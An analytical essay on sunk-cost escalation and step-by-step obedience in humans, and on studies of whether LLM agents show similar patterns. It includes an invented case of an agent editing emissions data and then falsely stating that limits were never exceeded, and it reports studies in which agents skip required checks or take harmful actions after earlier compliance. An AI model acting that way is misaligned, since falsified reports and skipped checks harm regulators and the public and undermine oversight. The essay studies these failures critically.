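# Escalation of commitment and incremental obedience: what human evidence says about AI agents that comply step by step

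## The human findings and how an agent's run resembles them

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a course of action after it has begun to fail, because of one's earlier decision or investment. In a related pattern, incremental obedience, people carry out an order they might have refused at the outset, because it follows a series of orders that each were only slightly worse than the last. Psychologists and organizational researchers have studied both for decades. More recently, researchers have looked for similar behaviour in AI agents, which also act in sequences, with a record of their earlier steps in view. Some experiments find that earlier compliance makes later compliance more likely in these agents too, but this does not show that the cause is the same as in people.

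### An emissions report in five requests

In an invented case, a factory must send a regulator a year of sulphur dioxide readings from its chimney. The manager gives the job to an agent, which is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. The agent can open the sensor file, edit it and write the report. The manager makes five requests, one after another.

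1. Fix a unit error in one month's readings.
2. Drop one faulty reading, a negative concentration, which no chimney can produce.
3. Drop a dozen more readings that are "probably" faulty, because they jump well above their neighbours.
4. Drop all readings above the legal limit.
5. State in the summary that emissions never exceeded the limit.

Fixing the units is good practice, and so is deleting an impossible value. The step justified with "probably" is the first doubtful one, because the readings that jump are also the high ones and nobody has checked the sensor. The agent then starts deleting readings because they are over the limit, rather than because they might be wrong. This change is a breakpoint, a step that differs enough from the previous one to give a reason for stopping there. It is easy to miss because the agent has already performed the same operation twice (select some rows,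 delete them, save the file). The closing statement is true of the edited file but false of the factory.

Suppose the agent does all five things but would have refused the last one if the manager had opened with it. Then the earlier steps affected whether it complied, and the case begins to resemble three findings about people.

Escalation of commitment is the closest human parallel when we consider the work an agent has already done. By the fourth request, the agent has cleaned a table and written half a report, and stopping would mean reopening all of it. Part of the explanation in humans is sunk cost. Studies find that people often weigh what they have already put in, even though they can't recover it and it should not affect their choice. Another part is self-justification, in which people continue a course to show themselves or others that their first decision was right. *Getting out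 of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) also lists the belief that a failing project is nearly finished, which would fit a report that lacks only its summary.

Obedience through graded steps depends mainly on whoever gives the orders. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks, increasing the strength one switch at a time. In the best-known version, 65% continued to the highest level. Someone who has just given one shock has trouble finding a reason to refuse the next that would not also have applied to the last. Similarly, an analyst who balks at the fourth request has to explain deleting a dozen rows at the third.

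Organizations drift without anyone giving a shocking order. Sociologists call one form of this normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own standard. If the factory had dropped its high readings last year and nobody had objected, the practice would by now have a harmless name, perhaps "outlier cleaning." A new employee would learn it as the method, and no one would need to feel that they were hiding anything.

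### How a language-model agent works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models autonomously using tools in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a text containing general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a message to the user or a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file. The harness executes any tool call, appends the call and its output to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another call. When the user replies, the harness appends the reply and the loop starts again.

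The transcript is this growing text, and a run is one agent's whole sequence of steps on a task. Bolin points out that in Codex the old text is an exact prefix of the new text, so normally nothing is removed or reordered. The requests are also stateless, meaning the harness resends the history each time instead of relying on the server to keep it. When the manager asks for the false summary, the model therefore receives the unit correction, all three deletions and its own cheerful confirmations, each labelled as the assistant's. A precedent is an earlier compliant step that is still visible in the transcript.

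A little notation makes the consequence plain. Write Tₜ for the transcript before step t, aₜ for the action, rₜ for its result, and θ for the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. Then

aₜ is a draw from p(a | Tₜ, θ), and Tₜ₊₁ = Tₜ + aₜ + rₜ.

θ has no subscript. The weights stay fixed for the whole run, so the model does not learn from the third request in the sense in which it learned during training. If step three makes step five more likely, the influence must pass through the transcript, or through something that the agent changed in the world and then reads back, such as the edited sensor file.

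Training happens beforehand, in two broad phases that *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights so that it predicts how documents continue, using a vast store of books, articles, code and forum threads. In post-training, they give it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights again to make helpful and accurate responses more likely and harmful ones less so. The model acquires most of its readiness to follow instructions and finish tasks in post-training, as well as its readiness to refuse.

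A model refuses by writing a refusal, through the same process that produces all its other output. Companies may put separate filters around a model, but the loop itself has no separate mechanism for stopping. To refuse the fifth request, the model has to write a refusal as the continuation of a transcript in which the assistant has said yes four times. Marks and colleagues observe that when a trick makes a single response open compliantly ("Sure, here's..."), the model tends to keep complying, since an assistant that began that way is probably complying. Whether four whole compliant steps have a similar effect is an empirical question.

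The harness can also affect whether an agent complies. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, found that models sometimes refused in the wrong format. The harness then discarded the refusal and asked again, and the model could comply on the second try. Someone who looked only at the final action would have counted this as obedience.

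### What carries over between steps

An agent carries text forward within a run: requests, tool results, the model's own messages and often its written reasoning (Codex passes this back in encrypted form). *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes how this text accumulates in a long-running agent until it reaches the limit of what the model can take in at once. Many harnesses compact the transcript before that happens, replacing it with a shorter version. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, has the model summarize the history, keep design decisions and unresolved bugs, and discard redundant tool output. Some agents also save notes to a file and load them later, even in a new session.

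Summaries and notes preserve some details better than others. In the emissions case, a summary might keep "removed faulty readings as instructed" and lose the word "probably". Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *The Memory Trap*. Agents did small coding chores, such as deleting a stale to-do file, and when an agent asked for confirmation, the simulated user told it to stop asking. The agent then wrote itself a note. By raters' scores, 93% of 599 such notes from five models were broader than the instruction behind them. For example, "go ahead, no need to check with me" became a rule never to ask before acting.

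The researchers then loaded the notes into fresh sessions with far higher stakes, including a change to payment details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in under 1% of episodes without any memory, and in 35 to 81% with the notes. Raw transcripts of the same chores usually had a smaller effect (10 to 60%), but the transcript did about as much damage as the note on tasks where the agent worked through a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of them harmful. Those tasks are uncomfortably similar to working through a list of rows to delete. However, the experiment jumps straight from trivial chores to grave ones, so it shows that a permission can spread but provides little evidence about graded steps.

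What does not carry over matters just as much for the comparison. A human analyst at the fifth request brings along a bad night's sleep, a memory of the manager's face and perhaps a growing dread of the regulator, whether or not anyone has written them down. The agent has no such store outside the text. Its internal activity may well differ at step five from what it was at step one, but each step derives that activity from the transcript and the weights. (Systems do save earlier computation to cut costs; this spares them work and adds no information.)

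This helps experimenters, because they can edit the transcript to show that a model pressed the first six switches, whereas they can't give a human volunteer a false memory of doing so without also changing other things about the person. Pihlakas and Dagohoy edited the transcript in half of their conditions, inserting a button press on every second turn as if the model had made it.

### When the analogy is more than a likeness

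Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) give a warning in *Lessons from a Chimp* that applies here, though their subject is the claim that AI systems scheme against their developers. They compare research on that claim to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers collected striking anecdotes and took them as evidence of grammar. Then Herbert Terrace recorded and counted what his chimpanzee Nim did, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without knowing it. The apes' behaviour did look like language, but the field lacked a control condition and a statement of what a more mundane explanation would predict.

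Three criteria follow for the present case, and an agent's behaviour should meet all of them before anyone speaks of a shared mechanism.

People go further when led by steps than when asked for everything at once, and an agent's behaviour must show the same difference to match the human finding. A single transcript that ends in a false emissions summary can't show it. Testing for it requires running the same agent many times with the five requests in order, and many times with only the last request on the same edited file, then comparing the rates of compliance. A third set of runs should have a long but innocent history, because Anthropic notes that models recall information less accurately as the context grows. An agent that has merely lost track of an early instruction to report honestly could look like one influenced by the earlier requests.

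Each mechanism requires different conditions. Sunk cost requires a past investment that bears on the present choice. Self-justification requires a decision-maker who made the first choice and has some stake in its having been right. The graded-steps mechanism requires only that earlier steps be available when the next one comes up, and an agent with an intact transcript clearly meets that condition. It is much less clear whether the agent meets the condition for self-justification, and a prompt telling the model that its job is at risk does not settle the question.

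The effect must also respond to the same changes in conditions. If I could use only one criterion, I would choose this one.

In one investment task, people escalate most when they chose the failing investment themselves. Barkett and colleagues gave this task to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model gave a failing division $4.65 million out of $20 million when it had picked that division itself, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. The difference is small and opposite to the human pattern. Under other prompts the same model escalated heavily, so a single result is weak evidence either way until someone varies the conditions one at a time.

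### Three possible verdicts

If an agent goes further when asked step by step than when asked for everything at once, there are three possible explanations, and the right one may differ from one human finding to the next.

The cause may be the sequence itself. Pihlakas and Dagohoy hypothesize that models continue recent patterns of action because those patterns are in the context, whether or not they still suit the situation. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) shows how strong such an effect can be at short range. The researchers inserted a one-token choice, harmful or refusing, and then asked the model for the matching tool call. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after an inserted harmful choice and about 3% of the time after an inserted refusal. Carrying out a choice already in the context is a much smaller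 step than sliding from a unit correction into fraud, so the experiment supports only the idea that models follow earlier choices, not that this leads to gradual escalation. If the hypothesis holds for longer runs, precedents written by another system should influence the agent nearly as much as its own, and a history of refusals should make the next refusal more likely.

Alternatively, the model may be reproducing a pattern it learned from human text. Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Many human stories describe a bookkeeper who falsifies one figure and then needs to falsify the next, and a model could continue the emissions story the way such stories usually go. It could also recognize a famous experiment and reproduce its result. Marks and colleagues leave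 open how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on models, with and without naming the experiment in the prompt, using either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, where a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer, the open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented a routine task. When the prompt named the experiment, it followed the group 83% of the time on the textbook version and 39% on the invented one. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either case. A study that used only the named version would have reported a human-like bias in gpt-oss-120B, though Bose allows that the name may have worked as an instruction.

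These two explanations overlap, since a model's habit of continuing sequences also comes from predicting human text, but they differ in whether the content matters. If an agent continues a meaningless pattern as readily as it slides into fraud, that suggests it is continuing the sequence regardless of content. Sliding only when the situation resembles a familiar human story is evidence that the agent is following a pattern learned from such stories.

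The remaining verdict is that the human effect comes from a motive that only people have, such as pride, fear of a superior or the wish not to have been wrong. Bose found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B under any condition and suggests the absence of such motives as one interpretation, but grants that behaviour alone cannot establish it. Where this verdict holds, an agent that behaves like a person does so for some other reason, and remedies that work on people may not work on the agent. For example, a manager can help a human analyst stop at the fourth request by making it less shameful to reopen the third, but this would not help an agent that feels no shame.

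## Sunk costs and self-justification in people

Researchers still disagree about why people stay with failing projects. Some point to pride, or the wish not to have been wrong. Others point to the pain of accepting a loss, being close to finishing, or a dislike of waste. They do agree on the rule people break, which is that money already spent should not affect the decision to continue.

### Why past spending should drop out

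Heath (1995) states the economists' rule that people should weigh future costs against future benefits and choose the action whose benefits most outweigh its costs. If a person has already spent S, which she can't get back, and expects going on to cost C and bring a benefit of B, then going on leaves her with B − C − S and stopping leaves her with −S. S appears in both, so it cancels, and she should go on only if B is greater than C.

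Suppose a company has spent $8 million developing a pump. Finishing it would cost another $2 million and give a 20% chance of earning $9.8 million, with nothing otherwise. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 9.8 = $1.96 million, so going on has an expected net gain of −$0.04 million. The company should stop, though only just. The answer would be the same if it had spent $80 million so far, or nothing at all. (If a rival would buy the half-finished design for $1 million, that million is not sunk, and it counts in favour of stopping.)

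In public debate, people often treat money already spent as a reason to continue. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote two US senators who defended a canal project in 1981 by arguing that stopping would waste the money already spent on it, $1.1 billion by one senator's figure. Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that the senators may have had other reasons for wanting a canal, but the senators evidently expected the waste argument to persuade people.

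### Staw's investment task

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw (1976) tested whether people find it harder to leave a failing course if they chose it. He had 240 business students play an executive at a company with declining earnings. The company could put extra development money into only one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. The students then saw five years of results and divided a further $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

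Staw independently varied who made the first decision and how it turned out. Some students made the decision themselves, while others read that somebody else had made it. Some learned that the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and others learned the reverse.

The students gave a division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had then failed. They gave less if they had inherited the failing division, or if their own choice had succeeded. When the division had done well, the amount did not depend on who had chosen it.

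Two simpler explanations don't fit this combination. A student who thought that a struggling division needed more money would have given it more no matter who had picked it, and a student who was just loyal to her own choices would also have favoured the successful ones. Staw concluded that the students were trying to make an earlier decision look rational, an idea he took from the theory of cognitive dissonance. Barkett and colleagues later gave the same task to a language model.

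### Theatre tickets and an unfinished plane

Arkes and Blumer varied the amount people had paid, without manipulating the first decision. The ticket seller at the Ohio University Theater charged each of the first 60 season-ticket buyers either the normal price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8, in random order. The seller explained the discounts as a promotion. Colour-coded stubs let the researchers count how many tickets each group used.

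Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those given a $2 discount and 3.29 for those given a $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed reliably (2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, respectively). All three groups could choose from the same plays, and prices were assigned at random. The money saved through the discounts cannot explain much of the early difference, since the smaller discount was worth about six cents a week.

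The design is elegant, but the results are rather fragile. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had bought tickets as couples, which left fewer than 20 people in each group, and the differences are significant at the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test. Oddly, a $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount.

Their questionnaires gave much larger differences. In one, the respondent runs an airline company that is developing a plane invisible to radar, and a competitor has just started selling one that is faster and far more economical. The respondent decides whether to spend the last of the company's research funds on its own plane. Different students answered different versions of this question.

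| Version of the question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Your company, $10 million project, 90% complete | 41 | 7 |
| Your company, new project costing $1 million | 10 | 50 |
| Your company, new project costing $10 million | 10 | 50 |
| "Acme Airlines", $10 million project, 90% complete | 37 | 21 |
| "Acme Airlines", new project costing $1 million | 2 | 35 |

85% would finish a plane that only 17% would start. Arkes and Blumer added the $10 million version because a $1 million plane might sound shoddy, and the answers were identical. The comparison is still imperfect, because finishing the old project buys a $10 million plane for $1 million of new money, and respondents with no prior spending were never offered that deal. A respondent could sensibly pay $1 million for a plane and refuse to pay $10 million. But the competitor's plane is better in every respect the story mentions, so it's hard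 to see the company's own plane earning back even the last million.

Two other groups of students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% when the project was nearly complete and 34% when it was only a proposal. Some people may therefore persist because they have come to think better of the project, though they could equally be giving higher estimates to justify carrying on.

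Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions looks like weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Students imagined having paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. Both trips fell on the same weekend, and 33 of 61 students chose Michigan. In a later version, the trips were prizes and the student had paid nothing, yet 44 of 86 still chose the one worth $100. If people choose the more expensive trip about as often when they have paid nothing, they may be taking a high price as a sign of a good trip. Arkes and Blumer treat this comparison as an inconclusive test of personal involvement, but it also casts doubt on whether sunk costs explain the first result.

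### How large the effect is

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviews more than three decades of escalation research and compares the many proposed causes, including sunk cost, using meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) covers sunk cost alone, pooling 100 effect sizes from studies published between 1976 and 2013. On average, people with high sunk costs persisted more than people with low or no sunk costs, by 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.63). If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with high sunk costs is more persistent than about 69% of the comparison group.

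Roth and colleagues separate decisions to use something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions to put more money into an unfinished project. The effect was 0.58 for the first kind and 0.44 for the second, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Time seemed to change the two effects in opposite directions. The effect of having paid for a ticket weakened as time passed, which fits the theatre season result, whereas the effect on unfinished projects was larger in studies with a long delay between decisions.

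Results vary widely around the average, and some studies found no sunk cost effect. Roth and colleagues describe a field experiment in Zambia in which researchers sold households a water purification solution at different prices. The price households paid did not affect how much they used. In a computer treasure hunt, players paid to sail to an island and then decided how long to keep digging there, and most ignored the cost of the voyage.

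Roth and colleagues calculate that it would take 148 more null results to bring the average effect down to 0.2. That offers some reassurance about unpublished studies, but it doesn't address whether researchers chose analyses that favored the effect in the published ones. The general effect probably exists, but any given task may not produce it.

### Self-justification

The interaction Staw found is still the best evidence for self-justification, because the money lost was the same whoever had made the first decision. Answers to the plane questions also fit self-justification. When the company was described as "your" company, 85% of people said they would finish the plane, compared with 64% when it was Acme.

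The most damaging result comes from a replication of Staw's own task. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) translated his materials into Polish and analysed answers from 365 people. Participants gave more money to divisions that were doing well. Having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect, and there was no sign that responsibility mattered more after a failure (p = 0.70 for the interaction). Only 11% split the money evenly, as people might do to get the task over with.

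Staw had asked the responsible students to write a short justification of their first choice. Białek and colleagues left this out of their replication, reasoning that it is not part of Staw's hypothesis and that writing reasons down improves memory for the material. The omission could matter, because if people escalate to defend a decision, writing down the defence may be part of what commits them. In that case the effect is real but requires more than having made the first choice. The replication's sample was also large enough to detect a modest difference between two groups, but detecting an interaction usually takes many more people.

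Other replication attempts had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), with preregistered analyses, reports partial support for Staw. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt repeated the study in 2022, and FORRT's replication atlas, a public record of repeated studies, lists their result as mixed. A reader who knows only the 1976 experiment should be much less confident in self-justification than the experiment's fame suggests.

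People are also influenced by sunk costs that someone else incurred. Białek and colleagues cite work by Christopher Olivola in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had put time and money into it, even though they had no decision of their own to justify.

### Losses that people have not accepted

Loss framing can explain escalation even when the decision-maker feels no guilt. The idea comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size, and each additional loss hurts less than the last. In Tversky and Kahneman's later version, a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88.

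This calculation uses the pump example again, without any distortion of the probabilities. If the manager still counts the $8 million as a loss, stopping is worth −2.25 × 8^0.88, or about −14.0. Continuing gives her an 80% chance of being down $10 million (worth −17.1) and a 20% chance of being down $0.2 million (worth −0.5), which averages −13.8, slightly better than stopping. If she has written the money off, her reference point is zero and stopping is worth 0. Continuing then gives her an 80% chance of losing $2 million (−4.1) and a 20% chance of gaining $7.8 million (+6.1), which averages −2.1, worse than stopping.

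| | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| The $8 million still counts as a loss | −14.0 | −13.8 |
| She has written it off | 0 | −2.1 |

The facts are the same in both rows, yet she continues in one and stops in the other. When she is already down 8, losing another 2 takes away only 3.0 units of value, compared with 4.1 if she had lost nothing yet. Success is also worth more to her, because it recovers nearly the whole loss.

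At these prices, the rule is to continue if the chance of success is above about 20%. A manager who still counts the loss continues above about 18%, which is only slightly too risky, while one who has written it off continues only above about 40%. Loss framing therefore predicts a big difference between the two managers, but mostly because the second is too cautious. It doesn't by itself explain why people pour money into hopeless projects. Arkes and Blumer point to the certainty effect, the extra weight that people give to outcomes they are sure of. Stopping makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves a small chance of avoiding it.

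The Acme questions are good evidence for this explanation. Respondents had made no decision and held no stake in the company, yet 64% would finish its plane and only 5% would start one. Arkes and Blumer also mention that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many gamblers are behind.

Loss framing does not easily explain Staw's interaction, since his students faced the same company losses whether or not they had chosen the division. An experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, which Białek and colleagues summarize, challenges loss framing more directly. The same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and the reverse in a task that measured their actual behaviour. If a general way of valuing losses were the cause, the effect should have gone in the same direction in both.

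### Nearness to completion

A project that has used up 90% of its budget is usually also about 90% complete, so it is hard to tell whether people continue because of the money already spent or because they are close to finishing. In one study that Roth and colleagues describe, willingness to spend more rose linearly with the share of the budget already spent, which both explanations predict. The plane questions don't separate the two explanations either.

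The theatre experiment is evidence against completion as a full explanation, because paying more for a season ticket doesn't bring the buyer closer to finishing anything. The meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues also provides little support for it. If completion had inflated the sunk-cost effect, studies of unfinished projects that didn't control for such confounding factors should have found larger effects. They found somewhat smaller ones, although the difference was not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level (p = 0.098).

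Completion also differs from sunk cost in how we should judge people who continue. A nearly finished project often has a low remaining cost, which is a good reason to go on.

### Waste and appearances

Arkes and Blumer's preferred explanation is that people don't want to seem wasteful. In one of their questions, you buy a TV dinner for $3, then an identical one for $5 because a friend is coming over. The friend cancels after you have heated both, and you can eat only one and must throw the other away. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 one. The scenario involves no project to finish, no bad decision to defend and no gamble that might recover the money. The 21 seem to have felt that throwing out the more expensive dinner was more wasteful.

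A second question separates the dislike of waste from persistence. A printing company has just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A bankrupt competitor then offers it an even better press for $10,000. When the company had bought trucks, 77% of students said they would take the offer, but only 53% did when it had bought a press. Here the dislike of waste made students less willing to spend, even on a bargain.

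The desire to avoid waste seems to be a real but somewhat inconsistent motive. In the TV dinner example, three quarters of the students didn't care which dinner they ate. In Zambia, households that had paid more for a bottle of purifier wasted more money if they left it unused, but they used no more of it than households that had paid less. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of later work by Arkes, reproduced the results of two of three scenarios. In one of those two, participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason.

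People may also worry about seeming inconsistent, with some reason. Umphres (2020) asked US adults to judge decision-makers who either did or did not invest more in a course of action. Participants rated those who escalated as more competent, warm and confident when there was a prior investment, and less so when there was not. The experiments and a replication included 2,754 people, and the result held with real money at stake. Worry about seeming inconsistent can't fully explain escalation, though, because people also honour sunk costs on anonymous questionnaires.

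### When persistence is reasonable

Some economists and organizational researchers object that apparent escalation is often sensible. Northcraft and Wolf (1984), whose analysis Arkes and Blumer discuss, argue that people in many such experiments have a rational reason to continue. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting, because each minute makes it more likely that the bus will come soon. Even *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) grants that a person can often recoup a loss by committing more.

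Continuing a project can also provide information. Suppose the pump company can split its last $2 million, paying $0.5 million for a test that shows for certain whether the pump will work, and the other $1.5 million only if it will. The expected net gain is now −0.5 + 0.2 × (9.8 − 1.5) = +$1.16 million. The right to stop after the test makes a poor investment a good one, even though the pump is no better and the $8 million is still gone. The value of that right is called option value.

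Reputation can also justify continuing. In the original version, continuing loses only $40,000 on average, so the company should continue if losing customers' trust by quitting would cost it more than that. A manager may also have private reasons, of the kind Umphres measured, that make it sensible for her to persist even when this loses her employer money.

The rule still holds. Information, options and reputation all lie in the future, so they belong in B and C, and S still cancels. But the objection does show that an observer can't call someone irrational just because she stayed with a project that was doing badly. The observer has to show that the past spending changed her decision.

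Random assignment can rule out reasonable motives for persisting, but it does so better in some experiments than in others. Theatre-goers who had paid $15 had no more to learn from attending, and no more reputation to protect, than those who had paid $8. Staw's task rules out such motives less well. Students who chose a division themselves presumably saw promise in it, whereas the others were told which division somebody else had favoured. The first group could reasonably remain more hopeful after the same bad results, so part of what looks like self-justification might be an ordinary difference of opinion.

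### What helps people stop

Knowing the rule about sunk costs doesn't seem to be enough to make people follow it. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski question to economics students who had covered sunk costs that semester, and a third of them chose the more expensive trip. Psychology students chose it about as often, whether or not they had ever taken economics. Białek and colleagues found no link between escalation and either skill with numbers or the tendency to check an intuitive answer, though their sample showed little escalation to explain.

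In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several more practical remedies. Setting a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed it, was among the most effective. The pump company might have agreed at the outset to stop if the prototype still leaked after $6 million. People set such a limit before they have anything to defend, so stopping later means keeping to a plan instead of admitting a mistake. The limit still depends on the manager's judgement, however, and a manager who is very attached to the pump may set a generous one. Making bad outcomes less threatening also reduced escalation, which fits the idea that people escalate to protect themselves.

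Another remedy is to hand the next decision to someone who didn't make the first. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, studied commercial lending at a bank and found that changing the decision-maker and monitoring more closely both reduced escalation. But some lenders resisted lowering a borrower's risk rating when doing so would lead the bank to intervene, and they then committed more to those borrowers. Dunegan also tested separating responsibility for the first and later decisions in a working organization, and found only conditional support. A new decision-maker may not be detached from the earlier choice, as the people with the bland cake showed.

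Simonson and Staw's remaining remedy was to hold people accountable for how they decide rather than for the outcome. A manager who expects questions about her evidence has less reason to risk more on saving a failing project than one who expects questions about the result. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could but did not reproduce the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability. FORRT lists the replication as failed.

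## Whether language models stay with a failing course

Staw's task only requires a participant to read some figures and divide a budget, so researchers can give it to a language model almost unchanged. Barkett and colleagues gave it 2,000 times to o4-mini, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, then ran another 4,500 trials with the model in different roles. The model escalated almost never or almost always, depending on the prompt.

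### One executive

In the first study, the model acted alone as the executive, 500 times in each of Staw's four conditions. The table shows how much of the $20 million the model gave, on average, to the division that had received the earlier money.

| | Division had failed | Division had recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose the division | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor chose it | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

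The model gave most of the money to whichever division was doing better. Responsibility for the original choice mattered only after a failure, when the responsible model gave the failing division about half a million dollars less, whereas responsible participants in Staw's study gave it more. Its behaviour is closer to that of the people in the Polish replication, who also favoured the successful division.

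Even the half-million difference may have nothing to do with responsibility. When the model made the first choice, the researchers also told it that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgment, which could make a model quicker to give up on a failing division. The failing division may also have differed between conditions, because the model picked the first division in one condition and the researchers drew it at random in the other. If o4-mini usually picks consumer products, any difference between the two divisions' figures would look like an effect of responsibility.

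The result may also reflect descriptions of Staw's experiment in the model's training data, since Barkett and colleagues kept his two divisions and his dates, 1967 and 1972. The model could then have applied the lesson and cut funding to the failing division. Without a version about an invented company, we can't tell whether o4-mini is generally careful with money or was drawing on descriptions of this test.

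In the second study, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to move the money to the other one. The results are hard to interpret. Barkett and colleagues report "escalation support" of 85.8% when the division had recovered and the vice president wanted to leave it, but their text describes the same figure as support for leaving. Under either reading, when the vice president proposed reinvesting in a failed division, the model supported it in none of 500 cases. But it also supported reinvesting in a recovered division only 5.6% of the time. Since it usually rejected reinvestment however the division had performed, its refusals are weak evidence that it resists escalation in particular.

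### Two peers, and an executive with a stake

In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before allocating the money. In every run, they were responsible for the first choice and the division they had chosen had failed. Peers who decided jointly escalated in 249 of 251 runs (99.2%), compared with 115 of 249 (46.2%) when one was the vice president and the other only advised.

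In the first study, the same model acting alone gave the failing division far less, under a quarter of the budget. Two copies of one model might easily agree, but that doesn't explain why they settled on the failing division. The study of pairs also had no runs in which the pair inherited the first choice, so it can't show that they stayed with the division because they had chosen it themselves.

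The amounts the agents allocated might have helped, but the reported averages are inconsistent. The paper gives the mean share for consumer products as 0.462 with one agent in charge, 0.992 between peers and 0.487 overall. Because the two groups are nearly equal in size, their means should give an overall average of 0.728, which is exactly the overall escalation rate. The group figures therefore seem to be escalation rates copied into the wrong column. If so, the paper doesn't report how much money the peers gave to the failing division. It also states that about 68 runs in each group would have escalated if hierarchy made no difference, but its totals imply about 182, and 68 is roughly the number that would not have escalated. These errors don't affect the counts of 249 and 115, but I would want to see someone rerun the study before relying on those counts.

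In the fourth study, the model played a finance executive who had championed one research division for over twenty years. The division was declining while its rival gained ground. The executive's stock options depended on the division, his job and reputation were at risk, he was going through a divorce, and he had a child's college tuition to pay. The model gave the declining division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in about 97% of runs.

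Barkett and colleagues compare the 69% with an even split. They needed to compare it with the rate for an executive who had the same stock options and divorce but had joined the company last month and never championed anything. Without that comparison, the twenty years of commitment could account for all of the effect or none of it. The stock options alone give the character a reason to favour the division, and because that reason concerns the future, acting on it isn't a sunk-cost error. The prompt also described the executive as a leader confronting sunk costs. A model that follows instructions will play the part it is given, and calmly closing the division would not have suited this one.

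The answers are also oddly clustered. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so at least half of the 2,000 runs produced one of these two figures. The study has therefore sampled one prompt very thoroughly, and its tiny p-values are little evidence of how the model would answer a differently worded story.

Together, the four studies show that a prompt can make o4-mini give money to a failing division. They provide no good evidence that money already spent makes it do so.

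### Wider tests of sunk cost

Several larger test batteries include sunk cost among many other biases. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases. Each of their 30,000 tests presents a management decision in two versions, one with a detail meant to trigger the bias and one without, and compares the answers. They report evidence of every bias in at least some of the models. A bias could meet that standard by appearing in only a few models, and the result doesn't show how strongly or how often a model honours sunk costs.

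*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same tests on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The trigger moved answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, but this average combines sunk cost with anchoring, neglect of base rates and a preference for the status quo. A large sunk-cost effect could disappear in the average if another bias pushed answers the other way.

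Bose tested gpt-oss-120B by comparing how often it continued a project with and without a sentence about earlier investment, and found little or no sunk-cost effect. The difference was exactly zero in nine of twelve combinations of wording, content and personality, and never more than 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. Bose also cites a set of tests by Pagliaro (2026) that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

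Bose's result is less decisive than it looks, because the model is told outright that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project is more cost-effective. Even if a model abandons the project every time under these conditions, past spending could still have a weak effect that would show only if the two options were more evenly matched.

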